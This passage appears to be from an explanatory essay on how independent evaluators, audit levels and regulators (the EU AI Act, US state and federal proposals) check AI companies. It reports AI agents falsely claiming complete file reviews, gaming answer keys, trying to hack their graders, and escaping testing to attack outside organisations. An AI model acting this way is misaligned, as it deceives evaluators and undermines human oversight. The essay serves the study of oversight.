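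CMS also publishes a measure called excess days in acute care, which adds up the time patients spend back in hospital during the 30 days after discharge. It includes readmissions and observation stays, and counts an emergency department visit as half a day. If a hospital bills a returning patient's two-day stay as observation rather than as a readmission, its readmission rate improves, but its count of days stays the same.

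A count of days combines how many patients return with how long they stay. One patient who returns for 20 days adds as much as 10 patients who return for two days each, although the second case may be stronger evidence about the quality of care at discharge. Hospitals can also lower the count by sending returning patients home sooner, which may be good or bad for the patients. Publishing the number of returns next to the number of days would preserve most of the information lost by combining them, but a penalty based on a single score still requires combining them.

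## Which of these fixes AI evaluation has tried

AI evaluators already use some of these fixes, and companies and governments are starting to introduce others. But few AI studies have scored the same cases from two sources and published the difference, as Geng and colleagues did for nursing homes. The clearest examples of such studies concern agents' reports of their own work.

### Grading the result of a task

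An evaluator can ignore an agent's account and check what the agent left behind. For the hotel booking described earlier, that would mean looking in the website's database for a reservation starting on 30 March. Evaluators regularly use this method when a program can check the outcome, as in programming benchmarks, but it doesn't work for tasks such as giving advice.

An evaluation's score can change a great deal depending on whether it relies on agents' reports or on logs. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in another 409. If the agents also reported a complete review in all 366 thorough runs, an evaluator who believed the reports would have counted 68 percent of runs as complete, compared with 32 percent based on the logs.

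Grading an agent by its results can miss how it got them. As GPT-Sol's runs showed, an agent can match the answer key without doing the work. It could also book the right hotel after reading another customer's messages, and the database would show only the booking. The agent must also be unable to access the grader. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the grader scoring them.

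### Questions the developer has not seen

Some evaluators keep their test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes private tests in even the lightest audit it proposes. Singh and colleagues found with Chatbot Arena data that training on prompts similar to the test's can raise a model's score without making it more knowledgeable.

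Private questions may stop being private once someone uses them, because an outside evaluator normally sends each question to the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on this material. Writing new questions for every test avoids the problem, but it costs more and makes scores harder to compare over time.

### Running the model on the company's servers

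Outside evaluators often run models themselves instead of relying on published scores. In January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, most had the same access as an ordinary customer. A few could test models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead.

The evaluator still depends on the company to provide the right model, because it can't see which model it is testing the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat could see which chimney they were measuring. Companies sometimes update a model in the middle of a test, or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator.

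Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had deeper access than most. Both have tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Brundage and colleagues describe the limits of such pilots, including those by the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research. As far as they knew, evaluators had received:

- access to the model through the company's servers, with its chain of thought
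- versions trained without the usual refusals, which show what a model could do if its safeguards failed
- a small number of internal documents
- one staff interview
- private assurances from the company on specific points.

Companies gave this access voluntarily, and even the best of it came late in a model's development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk also depends on how well the company monitors that use. Apollo is taking steps to become an evaluator based inside companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but that interest doesn't affect its point about timing.

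### Testing a model without copying it

A company usually won't hand over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy could run it. Evaluators have a similar reason not to hand over their questions. Secure computing could protect both. The company and the evaluator would each send encrypted material to a sealed part of a computer, which would run the test and release only the score. The hardware would also sign a record of the model and test it had run (called attestation), so the company could not substitute a different model.

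Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware attestation for their most demanding kind of audit. In January 2026 they considered such audits infeasible, but thought they might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon. Until then, they suggest simpler methods, such as reading sensitive files at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or comparing the statistical patterns in two models' outputs to confirm that the model auditors tested is the one customers use. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share, but auditors would then be relying on another model-written record.

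### Evaluators inside companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei had promised this in September, when he acknowledged a weakness in the company's safety reports: they run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

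In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices using company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

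Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

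Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a critical report. But it goes too far to conclude that METR can't be a meaningful check, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and wording. METR's work also offers slight evidence that inside access can change results, because data on unreleased models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Nobody has yet measured whether having evaluators inside a company makes the company's own reports more accurate.

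### Four levels of assurance

"Independently evaluated" can describe anything from three weeks of questions to years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose classifying audits into four levels, so that readers know how much an audit could have found.

| Level | Length | Main access | Could find | Could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through the company's servers, some documents, written assurances | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
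| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Favourable results picked from many | Undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models' weights, and any process or decision | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

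The first two levels differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. A level 1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor uses the company's documents as a guide but bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers directly, and it repeats a sample of the company's tests. If auditors published their scores next to the company's, readers could make the kind of comparison that exposed inflated staffing figures in nursing homes.

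Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all companies near the frontier and, soon, level 2 audits for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's eleven-week project inside Anthropic in 2026 was closer to level 2 in length and access, but it studied the pace of progress, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

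The levels are a proposal, and their costs are rough estimates. Several of the researchers who proposed them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo, and would gain from wider demand for audits. But they are open about what each level would miss, and note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who checks them

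AI evaluation has nothing like the Gujarat system of assigned auditors, central payment and repeat readings. Companies generally choose their own evaluators and can influence when those evaluators test and what they publish.

Financial arrangements differ between AI evaluators. METR was not paid for its work on Anthropic's progress. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a harsh report on a leading model could affect its other work.

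Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning from financial auditing. They note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had reason to keep Enron happy and was partly checking work it had helped to design.

Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. A draft federal bill that the company has shown lawmakers would let AI developers pay their evaluators if the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That would rule out a bonus for a good report, but a company could still rehire a lenient evaluator and drop a strict one. Brundage and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose their financial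 ties and would limit staff moves between AI companies and their auditors. From level 3 upwards, they would also require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

Routine checks on AI evaluators are still only a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that inspects American financial auditors, whose inspections have repeatedly found careless work and box-ticking. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and a competitor has little reason to be lenient. These tests check the developer, but nobody repeats them to check the competitor's work.

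Back-checks could be easier for AI than for pollution, because smoke changes from week to week, while a second team could run the same test on the same version of a model if the company kept that version available. Someone would still need the power to demand a back-check. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

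### Protecting staff who report problems

An employee may know about a test that the company never showed its evaluators. Whistleblower protection is partly in use, since California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report serious risks to the authorities. It is less clear how safely staff can speak to an outside evaluator, which was an issue in the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI.

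Legal protection for whistleblowers may not be enough if employees still fear consequences for speaking up. US regulators let Boeing certify 96 percent of the parts of its 737 MAX, according to Brundage and colleagues. Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator in this work, but in internal surveys 39 percent reported undue pressure from managers and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two crashes killed 346 people before Congress limited self-certification and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

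Brundage and colleagues would also pay bounties at level 4 to people who reveal hidden computing power or theft. The reward resembles a whistleblower's share in a Medicare fraud case, though no one has estimated how much it would deter AI companies.

### Europe's power to test models

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it, without needing the developer to agree to the test or approve the evaluator.

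The Commission's best-known use of its new powers so far has been to question OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office wrote to the companies after their agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that formal investigations could begin that month. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

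The Commission required these replies, but the developers still supplied the information in them. Testing the models or examining the original logs would provide evidence other than the developers' own accounts.

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during such tests. If the exemption is read broadly, the Commission could examine a finished product but not the testing in which these problems arose. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems is in an obvious sense operating in the real world, whatever its developer intended. The Commission and the courts have not yet settled the question.

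### American proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

American states have relied mainly on disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Massachusetts could become the first state to require independent evaluation. Its Senate passed such a provision in July as part of a larger bill (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). The House version lacks the provision, and the bill will fail if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

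*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes federal rules that would go much further. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access". Amodei argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others were safe.

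Mandatory tests have little force if the tester runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed an earlier framework that would have required CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute also suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts.

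David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A $1 million audit is a small expense for a leading AI company but could be a serious one for a start-up. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks had already objected that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, because it counts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as frontier. Computing tends to get cheaper, so a fixed threshold will catch more companies over time. Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic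 and OpenAI to slow down* (2026).

Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic supports regulation even when this brings accusations of regulatory capture, but he didn't answer the accusation. He gives a better reply in his November essay, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that liability is necessary but not sufficient, that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas, whereas a company trying to shield itself would normally want the opposite.

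Anthropic's draft bill makes that reply less convincing. Bot Mutiny reports that the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these provisions could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Sacks and Hashim could both be right, since a bill can cover too many companies and still require too little of the largest.
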